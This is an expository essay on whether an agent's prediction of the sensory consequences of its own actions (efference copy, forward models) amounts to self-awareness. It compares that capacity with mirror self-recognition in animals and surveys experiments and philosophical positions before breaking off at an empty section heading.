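# Whether Predicting the Consequences of One's Own Actions Is a Form of Self-Awareness, Compared with Self-Recognition in Animals

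## What it means to predict the consequences of one's own actions

In action prediction, an animal or a machine anticipates how its own movements will change what it senses. When a person turns her head to the right, the scene shifts to the left across her field of view, but she sees the room as still because her brain compensates for the shift. Biologists have found signals that help compensate in this way in animals from roundworms to humans, and engineers have given some robots a similar ability. Self-awareness, in the broadest sense, is an agent's awareness of itself. The best-known test for it in animals dates from 1970 and checks whether an animal recognises its own body in a mirror.

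Philosophers and scientists disagree about how predicting the consequences of one's own actions relates to self-awareness. An agent that can tell the effects of its own movements from everything else has, in some sense, distinguished itself from the world. Whether that by itself makes the agent self-aware depends on what the mechanism does and on what "self-aware" means.

### The fly in the striped cylinder

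Sense organs respond to light, pressure or sound in the same way whatever produced it. Shaking a branch, for example, stimulates the same receptors in the skin and joints as resting a hand on a branch that the wind is shaking. The example comes from the German physiologist Erich von Holst, quoted in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023). Effects on an agent's senses are called reafference if its own actions cause them and exafference if something outside it does. Both terms come from von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), *Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("the reafference principle"). Physiologists of the time mostly studied reflexes, and so asked how a stimulus leads to a movement. Von Holst and his colleague Horst Mittelstaedt instead asked what happens in the central nervous system to the sensory input that a motor command has itself caused (translated in Hoffmann,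 2018).

Their best-known evidence came from a fly. When a fly is inside a cylinder painted with vertical stripes and an experimenter rotates the cylinder, the fly turns with the stripes. This reflex, the optomotor response, keeps the visual scene steady, which helps when a gust knocks the fly off course. Yet the fly can also turn freely in a stationary cylinder, which is puzzling. When it turns left of its own accord, the scene moves right, as if the cylinder had rotated, so the reflex should turn the fly back and keep it facing one way.

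Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested whether the reflex switches off during voluntary movement. They rotated the head of a drone fly (*Eristalis*) by 180 degrees about its long axis and fixed it there with wax, which reversed leftward and rightward motion in the fly's vision. If the reflex had been off, the fly should have moved normally. Instead, it circled continuously in whichever direction it had started, according to Fukutomi and Carlson's *A History of Corollary Discharge* (2020). *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (2021) reports that the fly moved more or less normally in darkness, so the wax and the twisted neck did not cause the circling.

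Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that the fly's nervous system predicts the visual motion a turn will cause and subtracts it from the motion the eyes detect. Suppose the fly turns left at 20 degrees per second. The predicted motion of the scene is 20 degrees per second to the right. In a normal fly, the eyes detect that same motion, so subtraction leaves nothing to trigger the reflex. In the fly with the inverted head, the eyes detect motion of 20 degrees per second to the left. The difference is now 40 degrees per second to the left, so the reflex turns the fly further left, which produces more leftward motion and more turning.

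The evidence for an expectation depends on both the normal and the inverted fly. The inverted fly would also circle if it had no expectation and the reflex ran all the time with its direction reversed, but a reflex that always ran would hold the normal fly in place. If the reflex instead switched off, the inverted fly would walk straight.

In the same year the American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry reached a similar idea by experimenting on a fish. He rotated one eye of a swellfish by 180 degrees and covered the other, and the fish swam in circles. He then removed parts of the brain and the balance organs to see what would stop the circling. It stopped only when he removed the part of the optic tectum (a visual centre of the midbrain) that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry proposed that an internal signal about the movement under way meets the visual signal there. He called it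 a corollary discharge, because it follows directly from the motor command. *A synaptic corollary discharge signal suppresses midbrain visual processing during saccade-like locomotion* (2023) reports recordings from single neurons in the zebrafish tectum that showed inhibition timed to the fish's own swimming. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt called their signal an "efference copy". Strictly, as Fukutomi and Carlson explain, an efference copy is a signal that cancels expected input by subtraction, whereas a corollary discharge is any signal from the motor side that affects how the brain processes sensation. Many authors use the names interchangeably, and "corollary discharge" is the safer term for both.

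Recordings from flies have since supported much of the 1950 proposal. Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016), in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, recorded from nine visual neurons that drive the optomotor response in tethered, flying fruit flies, and found that motor-related signals silence them during rapid voluntary turns. A review of this work by Campbell, Lin and Krapp (2025), *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*, notes that the size of the signal in each cell varies with the visual motion expected for that cell, and that the signal is absent when a fly turns to correct for an outside disturbance. The source of the expectation is still unknown.

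### Predicting the effect and measuring it

A change in sensory processing during movement does not prove that an animal predicts anything, because its nervous system might instead detect the movement through sensors in the muscles, joints or balance organs and correct for it afterwards. Physiologists can distinguish the two by moving the body part themselves, so that there is movement without a command, or by preventing the movement and recording the command. Fukutomi and Carlson describe a case of each. Certain visual neurons in crayfish stop firing when the animal moves its eye, but also when an experimenter moves it, so sensory feedback could explain both. In crickets, a neuron that responds to air currents is inhibited whenever the nerve to the leg fires in a walking rhythm, even though the leg is restrained and does not move, and only a corollary discharge can explain this inhibition.

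Animals use both methods, sometimes for very similar tasks. In an autobiographical review, Mittelstaedt (1997) concluded that humans use an efference copy to keep their sense of visual direction steady during eye movements, while a pigeon in flight uses receptors in its neck to allow for the angle of its head.

Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, point out that almost anything that moves affects its own senses, and that an animal can use these effects without a corollary discharge. Sponges, which have no nervous system, have sensory cilia that register the water current the sponge pumps and can signal if the current stops. Comb jellies right themselves using a small weight that rests on sensory cells, and this organ works the same way whether the animal or a wave caused the tilt. On their account, the corollary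 discharge evolved later. Reafference is therefore much more common than action prediction, and evidence that an animal responds to the effects of its own movements does not show that it predicts them.

Reafference can also be useful to an animal. African mormyrid fish emit brief electric pulses, and Fukutomi and Carlson describe how a fish processes its own pulse in two ways. When the fish listens for the pulses of other fish, a corollary discharge blocks the response to its own pulse, because that pulse is noise. A corollary discharge enhances the response when the fish locates objects by the distortions they make in its electric field, because its own pulse is then the signal.

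### Forward models and comparators

Engineers and neuroscientists describe the more capable versions of this mechanism as forward models. In the *Oxford Companion to Consciousness* entry *forward models* (2009), Daniel Wolpert and Randall Flanagan define a forward model as one that describes the causal relationship between actions and their consequences. In its simplest form it is a function of two things:

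predicted next sensation = f(present state, action)

The state includes whatever matters to the outcome, such as the positions and speeds of the limbs and the weight of an object in the hand. The same command to the arm has one effect when the elbow is bent and another when it is straight, which is why the action alone is not enough. A comparator then subtracts:

remainder = actual sensation − predicted sensation

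and treats the remainder as caused from outside.

When a person turns her head 10 degrees to the right while her eyes stay still in their sockets, her forward model predicts that the image will shift 10 degrees to the left. If the image instead shifts 13 degrees to the left, the comparator subtracts the predicted 10 and attributes the remaining 3 to something in the world moving left.

Forward models have uses beyond this kind of filtering. Signals from the body reach the brain late and noisy, and Wolpert and Flanagan argue that skilled movement would be impossible if people had to wait for them. People swinging an object held between finger and thumb tighten their grip just as the load rises, too early to be reacting to a felt slip. Someone lifting a box expects to feel it leave the table at a certain moment, and reacts quickly if it leaves early (because it is lighter than she thought)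 or doesn't leave at all. This prediction error also corrects the model, so the next prediction is better. An inverse model runs the other way, from a desired result to the command that would produce it. The two models seem to be separate in people. In an experiment Wolpert and Flanagan cite, participants' grip force showed that they learned to predict an unfamiliar object's behaviour before they learned to move it along the path they wanted.

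The remainder left by the comparator's last step contains whatever the model failed to predict, which may include effects of the agent's own actions if the model is wrong. Suppose the woman who turned her head has just put on spectacles that magnify everything by 30 percent. A turn of 10 degrees now shifts the image by 13 degrees, and the comparator's output wrongly indicates that something in the room moved. Learning might correct the model, but Wilkins and Stathis raise another problem: an agent only ever receives self-caused and outside effects mixed together, so how does its model come to contain only the self-caused ones? They discuss a two-legged robot whose forward model other researchers had trained on flat ground. The robot successfully used the prediction error to keep its balance on slopes. But the training had built the pull of gravity into the model as if it were an effect of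 the robot's own actions, so Wilkins and Stathis remark that the robot would fall on Mars.

Their remedy is to include doing nothing among the actions. The self-caused effect of an action is then the difference between what follows if the agent takes it and what follows if the agent keeps still:

self-caused effect = f(state, action) − f(state, no action)

With the magnifying spectacles, the room appears to stop moving as soon as the head does, but with a real moving object, the 3 degrees remain. The method assumes, among other things, that outside influences would have been the same whatever the agent did. The mechanism separates effects by their causes, and this division only roughly matches the boundary between the body and its surroundings. If a walker startles a bird into flight, the flight counts as her effect because it would not have happened had she stood still, while a tremor in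 her own hand that she did not command counts as an outside influence.

### Four senses of action prediction

When people write that an animal or robot "predicts the consequences of its own actions", they may mean mechanisms of very different power. This report distinguishes four, using its own classification, which later sections also use.

The simplest kind of prediction is a cancelling signal. A command to move also sends a signal of fixed form to the sensory system, where it suppresses or offsets the input that normally follows. When a crayfish escapes with a flip of its tail, the motor circuit inhibits the pathway from the touch receptors, so the animal does not set off its own escape reflex again. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes a single neuron that plays a similar role in hearing in the chirping cricket. Such a signal can be graded, as it is in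 the fly, and still be very simple. Campbell and colleagues call the insect mechanism a "forward model", by which they mean a filter that turns a desired change of state into an expected sensor response. They add that it involves no understanding of what would happen if the animal decided one way or another. Even so, in their simulations of 36 combinations of system, speed and sensor delay, a controller with such a filter settled on a new target in 0.20 seconds on average, while an ordinary feedback controller took between 0.79 and 1.18 seconds, depending on the delay.

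A learned forward model uses the present state as well as the action to make its predictions, and changes in response to its own errors. Animals grow, tire and suffer injuries, so a signal fixed at birth would slowly go out of date. Whitford and Ford report that, across species, the hearing centres of the brain respond less to the animal's own voice than to other sounds, but that this reduction disappears if experimenters distort the voice before it returns to the ear. The brain's prediction must therefore include how the voice should sound, not only that the animal is calling.

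An offline model is one that an agent can run on actions it has not taken. To choose between jumping to the next roof and going round by the wall, a cat using such a model has to feed each action into it without performing it, use each predicted result as the starting point for the next step, and compare the outcomes. It also has to keep its predictions separate from what it is sensing now. Wolpert and Flanagan suggest that people do something like this when they mentally rehearse a movement without making it. A machine can have this ability without learning. In early artificial intelligence, programmers wrote down the effects of each action as logical rules, and the program searched through them for a sequence of actions that led to the goal.

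In a body-as-object model, the agent's own body is one of the things the model represents. Any forward model depends on the body, but it need not represent it. The length of an arm affects what f predicts, yet the model need not contain anything that stands for the arm, let alone for the whole animal. By contrast, an ape might judge whether a branch will hold it by treating its own weight as a fact about one heavy thing among others, so that the same reasoning would tell it whether the branch will hold its neighbour. Such an ape has an explicit self-representation, something in its mind that stands for the ape and to which it can ascribe properties.

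An agent need not acquire these four in order. The early planning programs had an offline model but learned nothing, and a robot's designer can supply a full description of its body from the start. Evidence for one of the four is therefore not evidence for the next. A great many animals have a cancelling signal, but far fewer have shown evidence of a model that includes themselves.

### The mark test

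Research on self-recognition, by contrast, began with a mirror. In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mark test with chimpanzees, which went on to touch their marks. An experimenter first gives the animal time with a mirror, often several days. While the animal is anaesthetised or otherwise unaware of the marking, the experimenter puts a coloured mark on a part of its body that it cannot see directly, such as the brow or the ear. The mark must have no smell or feel, so that the animal can find it only by sight. Observers count how often the animal touches the spot without a mirror, then bring the mirror back and count again. The animal passes if it touches the spot much more often when it can see its reflection. Careful versions add an invisible sham mark, applied in the same way, to check that the handling itself did not draw the animal's attention to the spot.

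Passing the mirror test is evidence of mirror self-recognition, meaning that the animal treats the image as an image of its own body. Inferring self-awareness from this is a further, disputed step.

Mirror tests connect the two lines of research because the reflection moves when the animal moves, which makes the reflection's movements reafference by the definition above. They are unusual, since they appear where an animal would ordinarily see another animal. An animal that can predict the visual effects of its own actions might notice that the reflection matches its predictions. How much more it needs to pass the test is an open question.

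### Self-awareness and phenomenal consciousness

Neither line of research is directly about phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to have any subjective experience. A creature could feel pain or see red without being aware of itself as the one who does, and a robot might represent its own body in detail without experiencing anything. Some authors do connect action prediction with consciousness itself, and *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* traces that idea through several writers since 1950. Wolpert and Flanagan, however, hold that most of the mechanisms of sensorimotor prediction operate outside consciousness. Both claims concern experience, and either could be true regardless of what one concludes about self-awareness.

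The term "self-awareness" is also ambiguous, as philosophers often illustrate with the story of Oedipus. He knew that the killer of Laius would come to a terrible end. He was the killer, so his knowledge was about himself, but he did not know that it was. An agent can thus have information about itself, and act on it, without being aware that the information concerns itself. Much of the dispute is over whether an agent that predicts the consequences of its own actions has only this kind of information or is also aware that the information concerns itself.

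There are four main positions. The first is that an agent that predicts the sensory effects of its own actions is already self-aware in a basic way, even if it cannot recognise its reflection. The second is that such an agent uses information about itself but does not represent itself, and so is not self-aware. The third, held by those who follow Gallup, is that self-awareness begins when an animal can recognise itself in a mirror, because only then has it shown that it can make itself the object of its own attention. The fourth is that self-awareness comes in degrees or in several kinds, and that action prediction and mirror self-recognition are evidence for different degrees or kinds.

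## The view that action prediction is already a basic self-awareness

Supporters of the first position do not claim that a fly thinks about itself. They hold that self-awareness has a very simple form, and that an agent has it once it can tell what it is doing to its own senses from what the world is doing to them. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent that moves must separate the sensory effects it causes from those it does not, or it will respond to its own movements as if they were outside events.
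2. An agent that separates the two registers a boundary between itself and the world.
3. An agent that registers this boundary, and uses it to control what it does, is aware of itself in a minimal way.

An agent that predicts the sensory effects of its own actions can make the separation in premise 1. If all three premises are true, such an agent is aware of itself even if it cannot recognise its reflection. Defenders of the view rarely state it this bluntly, and several defend only part of it. They differ most over premise 3, because "aware" can mean anything from using a piece of information to having a picture of oneself in the world.

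### Why a moving animal needs the distinction

When a worm starts to crawl, the ground rubs against its skin and stimulates many touch receptors at once. A similar touch that it hadn't caused might make it pull back, yet the worm keeps crawling. The neuroscientist Björn Merker, quoted by Giorgio Vallortigara in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, uses this example to show that even a simple nervous system has to discount the effects of its own movements. The problem is worse for animals with more complicated bodies. They have several sets of receptors on jointed, swivelling parts, and their own motion disturbs the input to all of them, as Merker (2005) points out in *The liabilities of mobility*.

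Premise 1 is nevertheless too strong. Jékely and colleagues note that comb jellies can right themselves without distinguishing a tilt they caused from one caused by a wave. The premise holds only for agents that need to respond differently to self-caused and outside effects, as the worm does with touch.

Premise 2 also needs some care, because the line between self-caused and outside effects is not the edge of the body, as the example of the startled bird showed. An agent therefore needs another clue to find out where its body ends. In *Animal Self-Awareness*, the philosopher DeGrazia describes an infant who touches her foot and feels something in both her hand and her foot. When she grabs a plastic block, she feels something only in her hand. She also finds that she can bring back the feeling in her foot whenever she likes by grabbing it again. DeGrazia thinks that experiences like these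 gradually teach her that her hands and feet are part of her. Of these experiences, only bringing back the feeling at will involves predicting the result of an action. She could notice the double sensation even if someone else moved her hand to her foot.

### Perceiving oneself along with the world

Much of the support for premise 3 comes from a theory of vision. The American psychologist James Gibson held that an animal cannot perceive its surroundings without also perceiving itself. In 1979, just before his chapter *The Theory of Affordances*, he wrote, "One perceives the environment and coperceives oneself."

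When a woman turns her head, the edge of her field of view sweeps across the room, hiding things on one side and revealing things on the other. The change reverses when she turns back. When she reaches for a cup, her hand enters the view, and when she walks, the whole scene flows past her. Gibson thought that each of these patterns specifies one kind of movement by the observer, and he called the use of them visual kinesthesis (sensing one's own movement by sight). The entry on self-consciousness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that the flow spreads out from the point the walker is heading for, and that her nose has the highest relative velocity of everything in view.

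Ulric Neisser, also an American psychologist, called the self that a person perceives in this way the ecological self. His definition, quoted in *The ecological self in historical context* (1994), includes the words "'I' am the person here in this place, engaged in this particular activity". The ecological self is one of five selves that Neisser distinguished in *Five kinds of self-knowledge* (1988) by the information each depends on. Another, the extended self, depends on memory and anticipation. In *The self perceived* (1994), Neisser added that the ecological self appears very early in life and, together with a self that comes from face-to-face contact with other people, is the foundation for the more intellectual kinds.

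Gibson's theory supports premise 3, but it does not require prediction. He held that vision registers locomotion whether it is active or passive, so a passenger in a car perceives her own movement as well as the driver does. If perceiving one's own movement is already self-awareness, an agent can be self-aware without predicting anything. The driver also knows how turning the wheel will change the scene. Neisser counted the experience of effective agency as an important component of self-awareness, and action prediction is a plausible source of that experience.

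### First-person thought without the word "I"

In *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez asked how anyone could learn to use the word "I". Many philosophers explain the ability to think about oneself as oneself in terms of the ability to use this word correctly. But a child cannot use the word correctly unless she can already think about herself as herself, so it seems neither ability could come first.

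Bermúdez answers that some first-person thoughts need neither language nor concepts, as Brinck (2000) explains in *On José Luis Bermúdez' The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*. Infants divide what they see into separate, bounded things without fully understanding what an object is. He argues that they can likewise represent themselves before they have a concept of a self. He calls the content of such states nonconceptual.

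It is less obvious what would make such a state a thought about oneself. Musholt's *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* lists Bermúdez's three criteria. The state must refer to the agent other than by accident, bear immediately on action, and be immune to error through misidentification, which means that the agent may be wrong about what is happening but not about whom it is happening to. Oedipus did not know that he was the killer of Laius, so what he knew about the killer referred to him only by accident and gave him no reason to act. By contrast, a woman who feels her arm rising may misjudge how high it is, but she does not first notice a rising arm and then work out whose it is.

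This is probably the best argument for premise 3. A corollary discharge seems to meet the same conditions, because the only motor commands an animal's nervous system can copy are its own, and the copy affects what the animal does next. The information is about the animal, and the animal never has to find that out. (Musholt herself thinks such information can guide an agent without representing it.)

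Bermúdez (2001), in *Nonconceptual self-consciousness and cognitive science*, finds primitive self-consciousness in visual perception, somatic proprioception (the sense of one's body from within), spatial reasoning and psychological interaction with others. He does not rest his case on corollary discharge, but somatic proprioception comes closest of the four to action prediction. On his account, it presents the body as a bounded object in space that responds to the will. An agent presumably discovers this control over its body by comparing what it tried to do with what happened.

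His claims differ on how early this begins. In a passage from the 1998 book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, he writes that "infants are born into the first-person perspective" if they pick up information about themselves from the start. Yet in *Ecological Perception and the Notion of a Nonconceptual Point of View* he argues that the information Gibson described is not enough for even primitive self-awareness. The agent also needs a point of view, which, according to Brinck's summary, requires conscious recognition of places and explicit memory. An animal that finds its way home by remembering where it has been may have such a point of view, but a fly's ability to steady its gaze is not evidence that it has one.

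Brinck objects that Gibson's theory doesn't suit Bermúdez's purpose. Bermúdez wants to explain behaviour by how things seem to the agent, which may differ from how they are. On Gibson's theory, an animal that misperceives has picked up the wrong information, and it has no inner representation that could be false. A forward model might serve Bermúdez better because its predictions can be false, as when the woman in magnifying spectacles wrongly predicted how far the room would shift. Her model was wrong about an image, but that doesn't settle whether it was also wrong about her.

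### A model of the agent in its world

DeGrazia sets a higher standard than premise 3. He defines bodily agential self-awareness as an awareness of one's own body as importantly distinct from everything else, because the body is directly connected with certain feelings and under one's direct control. An animal with this awareness does not try to eat itself. The awareness typically includes proprioception, sensations such as hunger and pain, a sense of where one is and that one persists through time, and an awareness that one can control one's body and act on one's surroundings. Action prediction bears mainly on the awareness of control and action.

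DeGrazia imagines a creature that automatically moves towards food when it needs food and smells some, drinks when it needs water, and withdraws from anything harmful. It may even feel hunger and pain, but it has no integrated model of itself within a wider world, so DeGrazia denies that it has bodily agential self-awareness. His description allows for a corollary discharge that stops the creature withdrawing from its own touch, so a simple cancelling signal is not sufficient for this kind of self-awareness by his standard.

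He contrasts this with a dog that runs through the house to the dog door to fetch a bone it left in the yard. The dog wants the bone, remembers where it is, has a simple plan for getting it and knows its own location along the way. This requires something like an offline model, which lets the dog represent a place and an action before it gets there.

Some neuroscientists use Karl Friston's free energy principle, a general theory of the brain, to argue that the brain models the agent itself. On this theory, an organism must stay within a limited range of states in a changing environment, and it does so by avoiding surprising sensory input. Its brain predicts the input and reduces the error, either by revising the prediction or by moving so that the input matches it. Because the input depends on the body as well as the world, the brain's model has to include the body.

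Limanowski and Blankenburg (2013), in *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle*, review attempts of this kind to explain the minimal self, the basic experience of being a self before any reflection on it. They quote the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who proposes understanding this experience as having internal models that successfully predict, among other things, the sensory consequences of one's own movements. Of the proposals here, his comes closest to equating basic self-awareness with action prediction.

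Some of the main evidence Limanowski and Blankenburg discuss, though, concerns touch and vision rather than action. In the rubber hand illusion, a person sees a brush stroke a dummy hand while another brush strokes her own hidden hand in time with it. She typically comes to feel the touch on the dummy. When asked where her own hand is, she usually places it several centimetres closer to the dummy than it really is, but not at the dummy's position. Limanowski and Blankenburg take this as a sign that the brain treats "this hand is mine" as a hypothesis and revises it when another hypothesis explains the input better. The illusion supports the idea of a predictive model of the body, but it doesn't show that predicting one's actions produces a sense of self, because the person doesn't need to move. They also define the minimal self as an experience, so their account concerns phenomenal consciousness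 as well as self-awareness.

### The body-self and the origin of feeling

Jékely and colleagues also write about the origin of a self, and a reader could easily take them to support the view. They say that an animal has a body-self if reafference links its movement and senses so that it can sense and act as a single unit. The body-self includes the sensors, the muscles or cilia, and the shape of the body, and the brain, if the animal has one, is only part of it.

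The placozoan *Trichoplax*, a flat marine animal about a millimetre across, shows how little this might take. It has no nervous system and no true muscles. Cells around its rim each contain a tiny crystal that shifts when the animal tilts, and individuals without these cells cannot climb a slope. Jékely and colleagues treat such gravity sensing as one of the capacities from which a body-self develops. By "self" they mean a form of organisation, in contrast to selves that involve complex thought and conscious experience. A body-self does not need a corollary discharge. Their work supports premise 2 because it describes how an animal can distinguish itself from its surroundings, but they do not claim that the animal is aware of doing so.

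Merker's argument is about consciousness, and it fits premise 1 much better than premise 3. He thinks consciousness evolved to help mobile animals with centralised brains make decisions, by presenting them with a stable world in which to act. The many corrections that keep this world stable stay outside awareness. If he is right, these corrections make an animal aware of its surroundings but not of the process that separates the effects of its own actions from other effects. A follower of Gibson could reply that the animal still perceives the stable world from somewhere, and so perceives itself too. That reply relies on Gibson's theory, and the comparator does not support it.

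Vallortigara goes further and proposes that efference copies explain why sensations feel like anything. He starts with a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Reid and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey between sensation ("what is happening to me") and perception ("what is happening out there"). Someone who reaches out and touches a small pyramid mostly notices an object, but if the pyramid moves and hits her resting finger, she notices something happening to her finger.

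Vallortigara proposes that any stimulus sets off a bodily response, originally at the surface of the body, and that this response has its own efference copy. If the arm is moving, the copy of the arm's command cancels the copy of the local response, and the person perceives only an object. If the arm is still, nothing cancels the local copy, and the person feels the touch. He thinks this needs at least a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and an interneuron, and he does not expect sensation in organisms that stay in one place. This hypothesis is based on how touch seems to us. Even if it is correct, it explains how an animal comes to feel something, and an animal could feel a touch without being aware of itself as the one who feels it.

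### Whether the view includes too much

If premise 3 is true in its simplest sense, a very large number of animals are self-aware. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) describe this consequence in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*. In their view, the simplest form of self-awareness evolved because an animal that moves about has to connect what it does with what it then senses. They say the ecological self would then count as what the psychologist Alain Morin calls public self-awareness, an awareness of one's perceptible features. By that definition, they say, self-awareness could date back to the first central nervous systems, and nematodes, insects, earthworms and snails would all have inherited it.

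Critics can treat this as a reason to reject the premise. People ordinarily call a creature self-aware to distinguish it from others, and the term no longer does this if it covers almost every animal that crawls. It would also cover some machines. The faster controller in the simulations by Campbell and colleagues predicted its own sensory input, and nobody would call it self-aware. To prevent an echo, a speakerphone predicts what its loudspeaker will add to the microphone signal, subtracts this, and transmits the rest. Limanowski and Blankenburg themselves cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's Good Regulator theorem, which holds that every good regulator of a system will ultimately become a model of that system, whether or not the regulator is alive. If self-awareness requires only a model that includes the agent's own effects, many control systems qualify.

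One reply is to accept the result. Kohda and colleagues are willing to regard public self-awareness as a very basic cognitive process. They reserve a more demanding kind for animals with a mental representation of themselves, which they argue their experiments have shown in a small fish. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise says that self-consciousness may come in degrees and be much more widespread than philosophers have assumed. Biologists already use the word "memory" in a similarly broad way, applying it to sea slugs without suggesting that they recall past events. The reply is consistent, but it makes "self-aware" mean little more than "uses information about itself to control its actions". Someone who holds that a nematode isn't self-aware could agree that it does that, so the two sides would be disagreeing only about what the word means.

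Supporters can instead limit the claim to sentient creatures. In *Self-awareness in animals* (2009), DeGrazia suggested that most or all sentient animals have bodily self-awareness. This limit excludes the speakerphone and perhaps the nematode. But sentience is a separate condition from prediction, so action prediction is no longer sufficient by itself. Adding sentience may not be enough either, because the imaginary creature in DeGrazia's later essay may feel pain and still lack this kind of self-awareness.

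A third option is to require a model that is learned and flexible. Learning alone is not enough, because even speakerphones adjust their predictions to the acoustics of the room. Flexibility is a better test, and DeGrazia suggests what it might look like. A snake that puts up with pain to reach the only food nearby is weighing one need against another, whereas his imaginary creature would simply withdraw. He also describes an experiment in which a frog's brain was surgically rewired so that it confused left and right when snapping at prey, but it still walked round obstacles correctly. The frog seems to lack a single picture of its surroundings that includes itself. DeGrazia takes this as evidence that frogs may lack bodily agential self-awareness, though he admits that it is only one experiment.

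He is more open-minded about insects because of an argument by Andrew Barron and Colin Klein. They think an active animal with good spatial senses does better to separate self-caused from outside effects once, in a unified model of itself moving through space, than separately for each sense. They believe structures in the insect brain support such a model. If so, a bee might have what a frog lacks, even though both must cope with the effects of their own movements.

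This last reply makes the view much more plausible, but it also changes it. On this account, the bee differs from the frog because it has an integrated model that guides many kinds of behaviour, and separating self-caused effects is only one of that model's functions. A supporter who gives this reply can still say that action prediction is part of a basic self-awareness, and perhaps where it began, but not that any agent with a cancelling signal already has basic self-awareness.

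## The view that action prediction uses a self without representing it

Opponents of the first position can accept that a worm distinguishes touch it causes itself from other touch, and that this difference guides its crawling. They deny that this makes the worm aware of itself, because a model can depend on an agent's body without representing the agent. A pendulum clock's rate depends on gravity, so a clock that keeps time at sea level runs slow on a mountain, yet no part of the clock represents gravity. Likewise, they argue, a forward model can guide an agent well without any part of the model representing the agent.

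The objection draws on two arguments by the American philosopher John Perry, one about what a person gains by thinking of herself as "I" and the other about what a thinker can leave unrepresented.

### The shopper and the weather

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes how he once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with a torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every lap, until he realised that the sugar was coming from his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That belief was true and was about Perry, but he stopped to straighten the sack only when he came to believe something he would have put as "I am making a mess".

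No description of Perry can replace the word "I" here. If he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. The same is true of the description "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi". In another version of the story, Perry sees himself in a mirror at the end of the counter and says, truly, that the man with the leaking sack is making a mess, without realising that he is the man. He has accurate visual information about his own body, but it would make him walk faster to catch up with the man instead of stopping.

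Perry distinguishes what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same kind of state, and each will look in his own cart, although each has a belief about a different person. First-person thought is therefore special because of how it leads to action. This raises the question of whether a much simpler agent could be in a state that leads to action in a similar way but contains nothing like an "I".

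Perry's second argument, from his 1986 essay *Thought without Representation*, suggests that it could. De Sá Pereira (2016) discusses the argument at length in *Self-Concernment without Self-Reference*. Perry imagines people who have never left their home, Z-land, and have no contact with anyone elsewhere. When one of them says "It is raining", the statement is true only if it is raining in Z-land, and the others act on it. But nothing in their words or thoughts stands for Z-land. They don't need a name for the place, because they never talk about the weather anywhere else. Perry calls Z-land an "unarticulated constituent" of the report. In de Sá Pereira's continuation of the story, anthropologists arrive and hand out mobile phones. Once the Z-landers discuss the weather with people in other places, they have to learn to say where it is raining.

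An agent's own perceptions don't need to represent the agent, just as weather reports in Z-land don't need to name Z-land. When the woman from the earlier example turns her head, her forward model predicts how the image will shift. The image is always hers, so the model needs nothing that stands for her. In the supermarket, by contrast, any of several shoppers could have been making the mess, and Perry had to work out which. A comparator receives copies of only one animal's commands, so it doesn't need to identify whose movement it is processing.

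Philosophers still disagree about how much words like "I" and "now" contribute to explanations of action. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) argues that an agent must take account of its relations to the world, such as the distance and speed of a ball it is trying to catch, but that these are generally not the relation between a word like "I" and what it refers to. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he originally meant. The objection to premise 3 doesn't depend on who is right. If action never needs an "I", neither does a forward model. If people do need one, the supermarket example suggests that this is because they can think of the same person in several ways, which a simple forward model cannot do.

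### Self-related information and explicit self-representation

The philosopher Kristina Musholt applies the Z-land argument to Bermúdez's claim that there are first-person thoughts without concepts. Musholt (2013), in *Self-consciousness and nonconceptual content*, defines self-consciousness as the ability to think "I"-thoughts, and argues that this requires explicit self-representation, in which part of a mental state refers to the self. Perception and bodily experience contain only self-related information, which is relevant to the agent and guides its actions without any part of the state referring to the agent. An animal can therefore have a perspective on the world without being aware that it has one. In *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, she adds that explicit self-representation would be a needless burden for an organism that can deal with its surroundings without it.

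This distinction lets Musholt answer what looked like the best argument for premise 3. Bermúdez requires a first-person state to be immune to error through misidentification, and a corollary discharge seems to qualify. Musholt replies that immunity makes sense only if a state could be wrong about a property while being right about who has it. A state that doesn't represent anyone can't be right or wrong about who has the property. Similarly, a bedroom thermostat can't misidentify the room whose temperature it measures, because it doesn't identify a room at all. On her account, a person's judgment "I am moving" can be immune to this kind of error when it is based on a corollary discharge, because the person never had to work out who was moving.

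When another philosopher pressed her on this, Musholt admitted that she wasn't certain she had a convincing argument against every rival explanation of immunity. Her view explains immunity neatly, but that doesn't prove that perception involves no representation of the self.

De Sá Pereira finds a more serious problem in the idea of implicit information. If the context of a state conveys the same fact about the agent that an explicit representation would, Bermúdez can reply that he needs nothing more. The state would already be about the agent, even though no part of it refers to the agent. Perry's essay allows this reading, because in some passages the weather reports merely "concern" Z-land, while in others each report as a whole is about it.

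De Sá Pereira avoids the problem by leaving the agent out of the representation's content. He suggests that an animal that sees a predator approaching represents only "the predator is coming towards x", which is true or false depending on who is in that state. This describes a forward model well. If an engineer copies a robot's model unchanged into a second robot of the same build, the copy's prediction that "the image will shift 10 degrees to the left" is true or false of the second robot.

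### The generality constraint

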